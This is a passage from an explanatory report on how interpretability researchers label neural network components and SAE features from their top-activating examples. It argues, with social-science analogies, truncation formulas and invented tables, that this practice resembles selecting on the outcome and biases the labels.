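# Selecting on the outcome when inferring what a neural network component represents

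## How a network component gets its label from its strongest examples

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way have no labels, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. One of the most common methods is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network, find the few inputs that give a particular component its highest values, and label the component with whatever those inputs have in common. If the ten passages with the highest values are all about dogs, researchers label the component a dog detector.

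Social scientists call this way of choosing evidence selecting on the dependent variable, or selecting on the outcome. A political scientist does it when she asks what causes revolutions but studies only countries that had one. Methodologists have argued for decades over how much this damages the conclusions. Interpretability researchers speak instead of sampling strategies and top-activating examples, but the method has the same structure. The outcome is the component's response, and each example is in the set because that response was high.

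### Neurons, directions and learned features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and it outputs one number per token. A direction combines many entries in the list using fixed weights, which also gives one number per token. Researchers became interested in directions because single neurons proved hard to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they activate in quite different contexts. It also describes one influential hypothesis, that the concepts people would recognise lie in combinations of neurons.

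A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding such combinations without deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a small second network, and its training data are the activations of the first. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, define it in two lines:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, maps x to a much longer list f(x), in which the function σ sets nearly all entries to zero. The second line, the decoder, approximates x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, with one column for each entry of f(x). Training rewards accurate approximation and penalises the number of non-zero entries. Each entry is called a feature, or a "latent" in some papers, and the whole set is called a dictionary. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and about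 a million features. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features were non-zero at a time.

Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, but the training objective measures only accuracy and sparsity, so a feature may have no clear meaning. Training can also produce different dictionaries for the same model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained SAEs from different random starting points and found that, depending on the model, only 44% to 68% of the features had a close match in another run.

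Neurons, directions and SAE features all assign a number to each input, and for labeling, this matters more than their differences. Here, "component" means any of the three, and "activation" means the number it assigns.

### From corpus to label

The procedure came from vision research. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus illustrated the units of an image classifier with the nine image patches that activated each unit most. Soon afterwards, Ross Girshick and colleagues sorted millions of image regions by a unit's activation, removed the overlapping ones and displayed the top of the list. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) describes similar studies of language models, in which people read the strongest inputs for a unit and looked for a pattern. In one of them, annotators worked from the top ten sentences per neuron. People cannot do that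 for a million features, so in 2023, as Paulo and colleagues recount, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read the examples and write short descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2. Other groups then applied the idea to SAE features.

A pipeline from July 2026 illustrates current practice. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) built it for *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* to measure how much such pipelines vary, and kept its basic settings conventional. They feed a language model (Pythia-160M in one set of experiments) 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and record each SAE feature's activations. For each feature, they keep the ten sequences with the highest activation, a number they call "standard". These ten sequences are the top-k set, with k equal to 10, and make up 0.1% of the corpus.

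A component outputs a number at every token, so ranking passages requires combining each passage's numbers into one. A natural choice is to take the largest, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. A long document can therefore rank at the top because of a single word.

The pipeline then puts delimiters around the words that activated the component, so that the labeller can identify them. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature whose marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and a reader can quickly guess that it responds to idioms. Paulo and colleagues also list the strength of each marked token after the example. In the AI text detector work, a token is marked if its activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum. Displays for human readers tend to use colour. Google DeepMind (2025) illustrates a feature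 for online scams with "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding" shaded in blue, darker or lighter according to the activation.

A person, or more often a language model, then writes the label, a short description of what the component represents. Van der Ben and colleagues use Google's Gemini Flash and ask for one or two sentences. Their prompt tells the model to "focus on the common pattern across all examples" and to say so if the pattern is unclear. Paulo and colleagues use a looser instruction that lets the explainer leave out examples it finds uninformative, so it can skip a passage that fits no pattern.

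The public mostly sees these labels on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many open models. On one page, a learned feature of Gemma-2-2B has the label "explains". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label, and the page's examples come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all. According to Neuronpedia, the method behind labels of this type gives the labelling model the top activating tokens, each with a window of 24 tokens around it. That model receives no text outside these windows, even if the component responds to it. Paulo and colleagues use windows of 32 tokens and expect their pipeline to do badly on features that track longer stretches of text.

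A labeller that has a feature's strongest examples can still focus on the wrong part of them. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that Neuronpedia's older method had labelled "citation numbers". In every top example, the token right after the one that activated the feature most was "8". A new method, which also uses the top examples but lists those following tokens separately, produced the label "say 8". Lin, who runs the site's blog, says that automatic labelling often fails.

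How standard is it to show only the strongest examples? Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, still describe summarising a feature's top-activating examples as a "prominent approach" in August 2026. Many research pipelines have moved away from it, in different directions:

- Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 examples from across the range of activation, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which studies SAEs for medical text, also takes 40 per feature by quantile.
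- Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe labels written from ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten random phrases that do not.
- McDougall and colleagues also show both kinds.
- The AI text detector pipeline, from October 2026, uses ten documents per feature and draws them from several bands of activation plus a band of inactive documents.

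Other researchers change the procedure more deeply. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose rival labels and test them on purpose-built prompts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) generate text directly from activations. A label in a recent paper may therefore not come from the ten strongest examples, so readers have to look up how the examples were chosen.

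Duplicates are easier to overlook. Web text is repetitive, and near copies of one page could fill several of the ten places, so the ten examples would then carry only as much information as three or four. Girshick and colleagues dealt with the visual version of this problem by dropping overlapping regions. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for labelling studies that includes the corpus, the number of examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of random draws, the explainer model and a measure of stability, but not duplicates.

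Existing labels are also used to train and evaluate new labeling systems. Meng and colleagues train a language model to describe features without looking at any text. They train it on up to 48,000 quality-filtered labels per SAE from Neuronpedia, which earlier models had inferred from top examples. They also grade the new descriptions by agreement with such labels, which they acknowledge are not established ground truth. Any bias in the original labels from selecting top examples can therefore carry over into the new system and its score.

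### Four kinds of input

In terms of case selection, the cases are inputs, the outcome Y is the component's activation, and the explanatory variable X is whether the input contains the concept named in the label. Calling a component an "online scams" feature means claiming that Y tends to be high when the input contains that concept and low when it doesn't.

Sorting every input by both variables gives a table with four cells. In an invented example, a corpus has 10,000 passages, 200 of them about online scams, and a component activates strongly on 50 of the 10,000.

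| | Activation strong | Activation weak or zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | a = 45 | c = 155 |
| **Concept absent** | b = 5 | d = 9,795 |

The table needs a cut-off between strong and weak activations. For an SAE feature, zero is the obvious cut-off, since the feature is exactly zero on most text. Neurons rarely have such a clear dividing point, so the analyst has to choose a threshold and justify it.

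A top-k set draws only on the upper end of the left-hand column. Suppose the ten strongest passages are all about scams. They come from the 45 in the top left cell. The set omits the five strong passages about something else because their activations fall a little short of the top ten. It also omits the entire right-hand column, which holds the negative cases (inputs on which the component is silent or weak). For a real SAE feature that column is enormous, since Paulo and colleagues put activating contexts at less than 0.01% of the total.

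Another reason the bottom left cell tends to look empty is that the labeller reads the ten passages first and then picks a concept to fit them. A label that left four of the ten unexplained would be a poor summary, so a competent labeller would look for another. In a textbook social science study, by contrast, the researcher has a candidate cause in mind before choosing cases.

Precision and recall summarise the table by treating the component as a detector of the concept. Precision is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept, a/(a + b), which in the example is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the component activates strongly, a/(a + c), which is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. The top ten passages give some evidence about precision at the very top of the range but none about recall, because recall's denominator includes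 passages that the ranking left out. A second component might activate strongly on 210 passages, 189 of them about scams. Its precision would also be 90%, but its recall would be 94.5%, and its top ten passages could be the same as the first component's.

This gap can be extreme in real features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses "sensitivity" for roughly what recall means here, and estimates it by generating new passages to fit a feature's description and checking whether the feature activates on them. Eight of the features studied had a sensitivity of zero even though their labels scored above 0.9 in automatic evaluation. The test may be at fault for three of them, because the generated passages began with the text meant to activate the feature, but this doesn't account for the other five.

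This report treats the component as the detector, but much of the literature uses "precision" and "recall" the other way round. EleutherAI treats the label as the predictor and the component's activation as the thing it predicts. Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and EleutherAI describes it as having high recall and low precision because it covers every activation but also many uses of "stop" on which the feature does not activate. With the component as the detector, the feature has high precision and low recall for "stop", because every strong activation falls on "stop" but most occurrences of "stop" do not activate it. The ratio a/(a + c) is therefore recall in EleutherAI's usage and precision in this report's.

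Papers also differ in whether "sensitivity" describes the label or the component. When Paulo and colleagues report that labels written from top examples have lower sensitivity, they mean that the labels miss many activating passages, which lowers a/(a + b). The feature sensitivity paper applies the word to the component. "Purity", one of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues compute, treats the component as the detector, as the definitions here do.

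### Where the comparison with social science gives out

In a neural network, the outcome Y is a component's activation, a number that anyone with the same model and text can obtain again. A historian of revolutions has to judge whether an upheaval counts as one, often from partial records, and colleagues may disagree. With the weights fixed, the activation is a deterministic function of the input, so a surprising value is never due to chance. If a passage about scams leaves the "online scams" feature at zero, something about the passage accounts for that, perhaps the words before the mention of scams. One such passage is enough to refute the claim that the concept always activates the component. A single peaceful country with all the supposed causes of revolution is less conclusive, because chance or errors in the record could explain it.

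The researcher also controls the selection. Historians have only the records that survived and that governments have opened, and these may differ from the rest in ways that no one can check. For a top-k set, the researcher writes a one-line selection rule, and the pipeline has to compute the activation of every passage before it can rank any. Van der Ben and colleagues had 10,000 values for each feature when they kept ten. Someone who wants the middle of the distribution, or a random set of passages that don't activate the feature, can go back to the other 9,990 and take them. If the corpus lacks the right passage, a researcher can often write it and run it through the model.

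These advantages weaken the standard objection to selecting on the outcome, because a defect that researchers can fix in an afternoon is less serious than one they can't fix. They also remove the usual excuse for leaving the other cells empty.

The largest remaining gap concerns X, the presence of the concept. The activation is measured exactly, but whether a concept is present is a matter of judgement, as it is in history. For the purity score, a language model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the pipeline discards the ambiguous ones. Filling the top right cell of the table, where the concept is present but the component is inactive, requires searching for the concept without using the component, which is hard when the label is vague.

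Some components also don't supply enough positive cases. On the Pile, van der Ben and colleagues found at least one activating sequence for 258 Pythia features, but a full ten for only 143. For the other 115, the explainer worked from fewer than ten examples, so the "strongest" examples were all the activating sequences found in the corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a dictionary of 131,000 features, in passages of 256 tokens, and found that 15% of the features never activated. That share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, so the shorter window had excluded some of the missing cases.

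## What cutting off the weaker activations does to the evidence

Keeping only a component's ten strongest inputs discards all the others that activate it, which may number in the thousands. This leaves a truncated sample, one that is missing every case below (or above) some value of the outcome. UCLA's *truncated regression*, a guide for users of statistical software, gives an example from education, a study that tries to explain pupils' achievement by their language skills but covers only pupils in a programme for the gifted. Econometricians worked out in the 1970s how truncation distorts conclusions, and political scientists later used their results in arguments about choosing cases.

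### Why the slope flattens

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate the problem with a scatter plot of imagined regional governments. X is the strength of local civic life ("civicness") and Y is the government's performance. Across all the governments, performance rises by 0.77 for each extra point of civicness. When they keep only the governments that score 120 or more on performance, the slope falls to 0.18.

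A region with little civic life needs some other advantage, perhaps a strong economy, to reach 120, while a region with a lot of civic life can reach it without one. The cutoff therefore keeps low-civicness governments only when their other circumstances are unusually good, which raises the left end of the line. In the figure, all but two of the retained governments lie above the original line, and those two are just below it. An analyst who saw only this subset would conclude that civicness hardly matters.

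For a component, X could be how clearly a passage is about online scams. A passage that only touches on scams gets into the top-k set if something else also raises its activation, such as a certain phrase or position in the text. Among the top passages, a clearer focus on scams then hardly predicts a higher activation, even if it does in the whole corpus. Choosing passages by X would avoid this problem. As Collier and Mahoney point out, Y can still take any value when researchers select on X, so the expected slope of a linear relationship stays the same.

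They also consider a researcher who cares only about high performers and doesn't want to generalise beyond them. Their figure includes one government near the bottom of the retained range and another near the top. Civicness seems to explain little of the difference between the two when estimated from the truncated sample, but nearly all of it when estimated from the full set. So even this researcher learns more from the wider comparison, provided that the same causes operate across the whole range, which is doubtful for many neural network components.

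### How large the distortion is

If X and Y are jointly normal, there is an exact formula. Let both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ, so that the slope of Y on X in the full data is also ρ. Keep only the cases with Y above a cutoff α, and define

λ = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

δ = λ(λ − α)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative distribution. Here λ is the average of Y among the retained cases, and δ is the fraction of Y's variance that the cutoff removes. The covariance of X and Y shrinks by the same fraction, to ρ(1 − δ). The variance of X shrinks less, to 1 − ρ²δ, because the cutoff affects X only through its correlation with Y. Dividing the covariance by the variance of X gives

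truncated slope = ρ(1 − δ) / (1 − ρ²δ)

The correlation falls too, to ρ times the square root of (1 − δ)/(1 − ρ²δ). For ρ = 0.7, a strong relationship by most standards, the results are:

| Share of cases kept | Slope of Y on X | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Dropping the lower half of the cases already causes much of the fall in the correlation. The last row matches the pipeline of van der Ben and colleagues, which keeps ten sequences out of 10,000. With ten cases, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.3, so a labeller could easily see no relationship or a negative one.

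In the same model, X averages 1.87 standard deviations above its mean among cases in the top 1% of Y. The combined effect of everything else that influences Y averages 1.90 of its own standard deviations above its mean, so the other causes are typically about as extreme as X in these cases.

Truncation doesn't change the regression slope for predicting X from Y. That slope is the covariance divided by the variance of Y, which is ρ(1 − δ)/(1 − δ) = ρ. So truncating on the activation doesn't bias an estimate of what inputs at a given high activation contain, though it does bias an estimate of how the activation depends on what an input contains.

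Most SAE features are zero on nearly all inputs and have a long upper tail. Because real activations are not normally distributed, the table shows the direction of the bias better than its size. If the concept itself produces the long tail, it also accounts for the strongest activations, and more of the slope remains after the cutoff. If something else produces the tail, the top-k set may provide very little evidence about the concept.

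James Heckman, an economist whose papers from the 1970s Collier and Mahoney draw on, described this kind of bias as the result of a missing variable. Write Y = βX + u, where u stands for all the other causes and is unrelated to X in the full population. Among cases above a cutoff c, the average outcome at a given X is

E[Y | X, Y > c] = βX + E[u | u > c − βX]

When β is positive, the last term is large for small X, because a case with small X needs a large u to clear the cutoff, and it shrinks as X grows. A regression that omits this term therefore underestimates the effect of X. Heckman estimated the term for each case and included it in the regression as an extra variable. The estimate relies on assumptions about how u is distributed and how cases got into the sample. An economist who never observes the missing outcomes has to make assumptions of this kind, but an interpretability researcher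 can just use the discarded activations.

### Details that only extreme cases share

People who label components rarely fit a line to ten examples, so the flattened slope may do limited harm by itself. Collier and Mahoney describe an error closer to what labellers do, which they call "complexification based on extreme cases". Someone who studies extreme cases closely is well placed to find the unusual combination of causes that made them extreme. The finding may well be right for those cases, but it is a mistake to assume that the same combination explains the outcome everywhere.

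Collier and Mahoney use Michael Porter's study of industrial competitiveness as an example. Porter compared successful and unsuccessful industries, but only within ten important trading nations that were already competitive or rapidly becoming so. He concluded that the issues facing each nation were unique. Collier and Mahoney suggest that the choice of nations may have led him to this conclusion, because factors that make a whole economy competitive could not vary much among the ten. They don't think studying each case more closely would solve the problem, because the researcher would learn more about cases that were still unrepresentative.

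A small invented model shows how this can happen with a component. Let A and B be two properties of a text, say legal vocabulary and a mention of money. Each occurs in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, and the activation is

Y = 2A + 2B + e

where e stands for everything else about the input and follows a standard normal distribution. Either property adds 2 to the activation, whether or not the other is present. In a corpus of 10,000 inputs, the expected numbers are:

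| | All inputs | Activation above 2 | Activation above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 100 | 98 | 16 |
| Exactly one | 1,800 | 900 | 2 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 184 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,182 | 18 |

Before rounding, about 87% of the inputs with activations above 5 have both properties, compared with only about 8% of those above 2. A labeller who reads the strongest examples will probably write "legal text about money". That describes the examples well, but it wrongly suggests that the component activates only when both properties are present. The 1,800 inputs with exactly one property have an average activation of 2, compared with 0 for inputs with neither.

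The slope also flattens here. In the whole corpus, the average activation is 2 higher for inputs with A than for inputs without it. Among inputs with activations above 5, the difference is about 0.2.

The top examples don't reliably distinguish this component from one that needs both properties. Suppose a second component has Y = 4AB + e, so that A or B alone has no effect. Practically all its inputs above 5 would contain both. But ten inputs drawn at random from those above 5 for the first component would also all contain both about a quarter of the time. Inputs with only A or only B would readily distinguish the two components, but a top-k set has few or none of them.

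The cutoff also creates a relationship between A and B that doesn't exist in the corpus. An input without B can exceed the threshold only if it has A or a very large e. Among the inputs above 5, A is present in 99.8% of those without B and 93% of those with B. Above 2, the figures are 71% and 18%, and the correlation between the two properties is −0.53. Statisticians call a variable with two or more causes a collider. Selecting on a collider can produce a false association among its causes, which is called collider bias. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, describe this bias as related to selection on the dependent variable but distinct from it, and it can arise even when nobody deliberately chooses the cases. Their example is research on whether oil keeps autocracies in power. Such research usually covers all existing countries, but they argue that on the Arabian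 Peninsula, oil affected which territories became sovereign states at all. After they correct for this, the effect of oil on autocratic survival is negligible.

In the invented example, showing the labeller more of the top range would only replace one wrong conclusion with another. With a cutoff of 5, A and B seem to belong together. With a cutoff of 2, most examples contain one and lack the other, so a labeller might think that the component responds to either property but not to both together.

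Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse this kind of instability for vision models. They treat a search for high-activation images as a draw from a truncated distribution. If p(x) is the natural distribution of images and s(x) the activation, keeping only images with s(x) > m gives

q(x) = p(x) / P(s > m) for images above m, and 0 for all others.

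Zhou and colleagues argue that for rare events, much of this distribution lies just above the cutoff, so small changes in m can replace many of the examples. In the invented component, for instance, about 61% of the inputs above 5 fall between 5 and 5.5. They propose weighting every image by exp(βs(x)) instead, which favours strong activations without a sharp cutoff. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they set both methods to the same high average activation and then raised the target slightly. The truncated distribution changed almost twice as much as the weighted one, though the gap was smaller at a lower target. These results concern whole distributions, so they don't show how often a real label would change.

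### What components respond to below the top

Measurements suggest that a component's strongest activations often show only a special case of what it responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four features, they had another model rate how well the text fitted the feature's label across about 1,000 activations. The strongest activations all fitted well, but the fit became worse as activations weakened. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also responds weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and a "transit infrastructure" feature responds weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to pass parts through. The researchers chose these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so a typical feature's label may fit less well.

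They list several possible explanations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE may have separated features imperfectly, or overlapping features may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations. The last possibility is complexification again, since "Golden Gate Bridge" could be the extreme case of a feature for famous landmarks. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader of the paper worried that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The reader estimated by eye from the published graph that the Golden Gate label fits under 10% of the activations.

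Later papers describe similar cases, where a label based on the top examples would be too narrow. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Zhou and colleagues show a feature in the image model DINOv3 that activates weakly on tennis courts and more strongly on tennis balls.

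Other components respond to entirely different things at different activation strengths. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided the activation range of some neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 into eight equal bands and counted which kinds of image fell into each. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, which methods that examine only the highest activations miss. Neuron 140 is more consistent, since it responds to birds across its whole range, though to different kinds at different strengths.

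One proposal is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. On ResNet-50, predictions from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three earlier methods that concentrate on high activations. Some of the gain may come from allowing up to ten concepts per neuron, since the earlier methods gave only one description, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using the full range.

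*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) offers a reason why subjects might change with activation strength. A neuron's activations for inputs that share a concept form a roughly bell-shaped cluster, and the paper reports that different concepts have clusters with different centres. The invented component is similar, with clusters centred at 0, 2 and 4. A top-k set mostly samples the cluster with the highest centre, unless another one is much larger or more spread out. Instead of taking a top-k set, the paper gives each concept a band of activation, which is its average activation plus or minus τ standard deviations. These bands can overlap heavily. With τ = 2, the band in the invented example would run from 0 to 4 for inputs with one property and from 2 to 6 for inputs with both.

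Such examples can't show how common the pattern is, because researchers choose them for being clear. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measure it more systematically in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They trained SAEs on four layers of a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and divided each feature's activations into deciles by strength. They then showed a reader four passages from one decile and one that did not activate the feature, and asked which was the odd one out. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

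The authors did the task themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest, but it was still well above chance for the weakest, so the weak activations in these SAEs are evidently not just noise. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in the lower deciles too.

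But all four activating passages come from the same decile, so the test shows only that the passages in a decile resemble one another. A feature that responded to snow in its top decile and dogs in its bottom one could score well in both, and a label written from the top decile would still be wrong for most of the range. Paulo and Belrose also ran a version that compares deciles, with all five passages drawn from the feature's activating examples, four from one decile and one from another. If activation strength made no difference to content, a reader could only guess which passage was the odd one out. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four came from the highest. When the deciles were swapped, the model did worse than chance, at about 13%.

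They take this to rule out the idea that most of the features stand for a single yes-or-no concept. The asymmetry doesn't fit a smooth scale from weak to strong either, because on such a scale a reader should find both kinds of intruder about equally easily. Perhaps strong examples share a narrow theme, so a weak one stands out among them, while weak examples are so varied that a strong one does not.

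### Whether the weaker activations matter

A defender of top examples can accept all this and still argue that weaker activations don't matter much. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so they find it encouraging that labels fit best there.

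That reply is about the effect of one activation, but the top range's share of a component's total effect also depends on how many weaker activations there are. Oikarinen and Weng measured this total for ResNet-50 by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 test images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest activation.

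| Images included, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

The top 100 of the 50,000 images supply only 1.5% of the total effect. The defender is right that strong activations matter more individually, since each of these images has nearly eight times the average effect, but they would need 250 times the average to supply half of the total. The 15 images that one popular labelling method examines supply about 0.25%.

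These figures probably overstate the case against top examples. The calculation adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so small random changes add to the total when they might otherwise cancel out. Suppose that only the invented component's positive activations have any effect, and that the effect is proportional to the activation. Inputs above 5 then supply 1.4% of the total, close to the figure for ResNet's top 100 images. Inputs with exactly one property supply about 50%, and a label that requires both properties leaves these out. But inputs with neither property supply another 45%, even though activity on those inputs is unrelated to A or B. Much of a large total from weak activations could therefore be noise.

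The ResNet percentages also don't transfer directly to SAE features, because a feature's effect can only come from the few inputs that activate it. The relevant measure is how that effect is spread among those inputs.

Some SAEs use a function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero unless the value exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so near-zero activations cannot occur. In an SAE of this type for Gemma 3 27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and that only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of it. It is therefore hard to argue that weak activations in such an SAE are just leakage around zero. But exceeding the threshold doesn't show that the label fits, since a Golden Gate feature could be well above its threshold on a passage about the Eiffel Tower.

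The same measurements suggest that the top decile of a feature's activations supplies less than half of its summed activation. Because the top decile contains only a tenth of the activations, its average would have to be nine times the average of the rest to supply half. In the Gemma SAE, the 95th percentile of activation was less than six times the 5th percentile. These percentiles pool many features, and summed activation is only a proxy for effect on the output, so this rough estimate could be far off for any particular feature.

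In Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on a token. If 300 were active, about 30 of them on average would be in the top decile of their own activations. A researcher who uses labels based on top examples to work out what the model is computing at that token is therefore applying most of those labels outside the activation range that produced them.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed weak activations altogether in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They had observed that many SAE features make sense only when they activate strongly. One feature, for example, responds to documentation inside Python code in its top seven deciles and to all sorts of text below that. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and forced every feature to be either 0 or 1, so that it had no weak range in which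 to carry extra information.

The average feature became more interpretable, but the reconstruction got worse, and some new features activated on a large share of tokens without any clear meaning. One activated on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary version exceeded 10%. When the researchers weighted features by how often they activate, the ordinary version scored slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information formerly held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features, which would mean the model needs it. The experiment alone can't establish this, because a 0-or-1 rule also erases the differences among strong activations, which could account for some of the worse reconstruction.

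They also compared how much interpretable and uninterpretable features matter. They sorted features by interpretability score into groups with about the same total number of activations, then removed one group at a time. Removing any group raised the model's prediction error by nearly the same amount, except for two groups at the very top of the interpretability scale. The test compared whole features rather than the strong and weak activations of a single feature, but it gives little support to the assumption that activity without a clear meaning can safely be ignored.

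## What it proves when every top example shares a property

Suppose the ten passages that activate a component most strongly are all about online scams. The activation is high and the concept is present in every passage, so neither varies within this set. Political scientists disagree about whether anyone can learn about causes from cases like these.

King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, take the strictest position. If every case has the same outcome, they write, "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes of the dependent variable" unless the researcher also considers cases with other outcomes. They advise against such designs and criticise Porter's study of competitive nations for using one. Porter could list the conditions that successful nations shared, but without a control group he couldn't tell whether unsuccessful nations had them too.

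The political scientist Douglas Dion answered this objection in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998). His answer depends on what the researcher is claiming. X is a sufficient condition for Y if Y always occurs with X, so a researcher tests that claim by collecting cases of X and checking whether Y occurred. X is a necessary condition for Y if Y never occurs without X, so a researcher tests that claim by collecting cases of Y, which is selecting on the outcome, and checking whether X was present. For example, only a revolution without a state crisis can refute the claim that revolutions require one, and a list of revolutions will include any such case. Dion adds that Porter describes several of his conditions as necessary, and on that reading it was reasonable to study successful nations.

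A label usually implies both kinds of claim. "Online scams" suggests that strong activation requires text about scams and that such text produces strong activation. The top-k set can support the first claim but provides no evidence about the second.

### Defeats and revolutions in Latin America

The two sides disagree about one small table. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad. She checked other parts of her argument against some countries without revolutions, but not this part. Barbara Geddes therefore tested it on nine Latin American countries in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). All nine had the other features that Skocpol thought mattered, such as self-governing villages and a landowning class with its own economic base. Geddes counted a country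 as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Defeated within 20 years** | 1 (Bolivia, 1952) | 7 |
| **Not defeated** | 2 (Mexico, 1910; Nicaragua, 1979) | all others |

If Skocpol meant that foreign threats are sufficient for revolution, the seven defeats without a revolution are counterexamples. If she meant that they are necessary, only the "Revolution" column matters, and it contains two counterexamples, Mexico and Nicaragua. Dion accepts that Skocpol's theory fails on both readings if Geddes classified those two countries correctly. Geddes concedes that a looser definition of threat might move them into the top row, but expects it would also add dozens of cases of threat without revolution. Dion replies that those cases are irrelevant to a necessary condition.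 The looser definition could therefore remove the counterexamples to the claim that threats are necessary, but it would add more to the claim that they are sufficient.

Collier and Mahoney question whether the table tests Skocpol's theory at all, because she had limited the theory to wealthy agrarian states with no colonial past and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia.

A third reading is that defeat makes revolution more likely without being necessary or sufficient. Sekhon (2004) points out in *Quality Meets Quantity* that the table supports this reading. One of the eight defeats led to revolution. To estimate the rate without defeat, Sekhon needed a number for the cell that Geddes had filled with "all others", so he divided the remaining history into 20-year blocks. There are about 34 blocks if only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table are counted, and about 67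 if all nine are. Including the two revolutions that occurred without defeat, the rate is about 1 in 18 or 1 in 34, both well below 1 in 8.

Sekhon reports a probability of about 94% that the rate is higher after defeat, which corresponds to the larger count. If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, the same calculation with 34 blocks gives about 83%. Both results lean towards Skocpol, but they don't show that defeat causes revolution. As Sekhon notes, weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions.

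Many labels are best read in this third way, as claims that a concept makes strong activation more likely. A top-k set covers only part of one column of the table, and according to Sekhon, nobody disputes that testing such a claim requires all four cells.

### How many matching examples it takes

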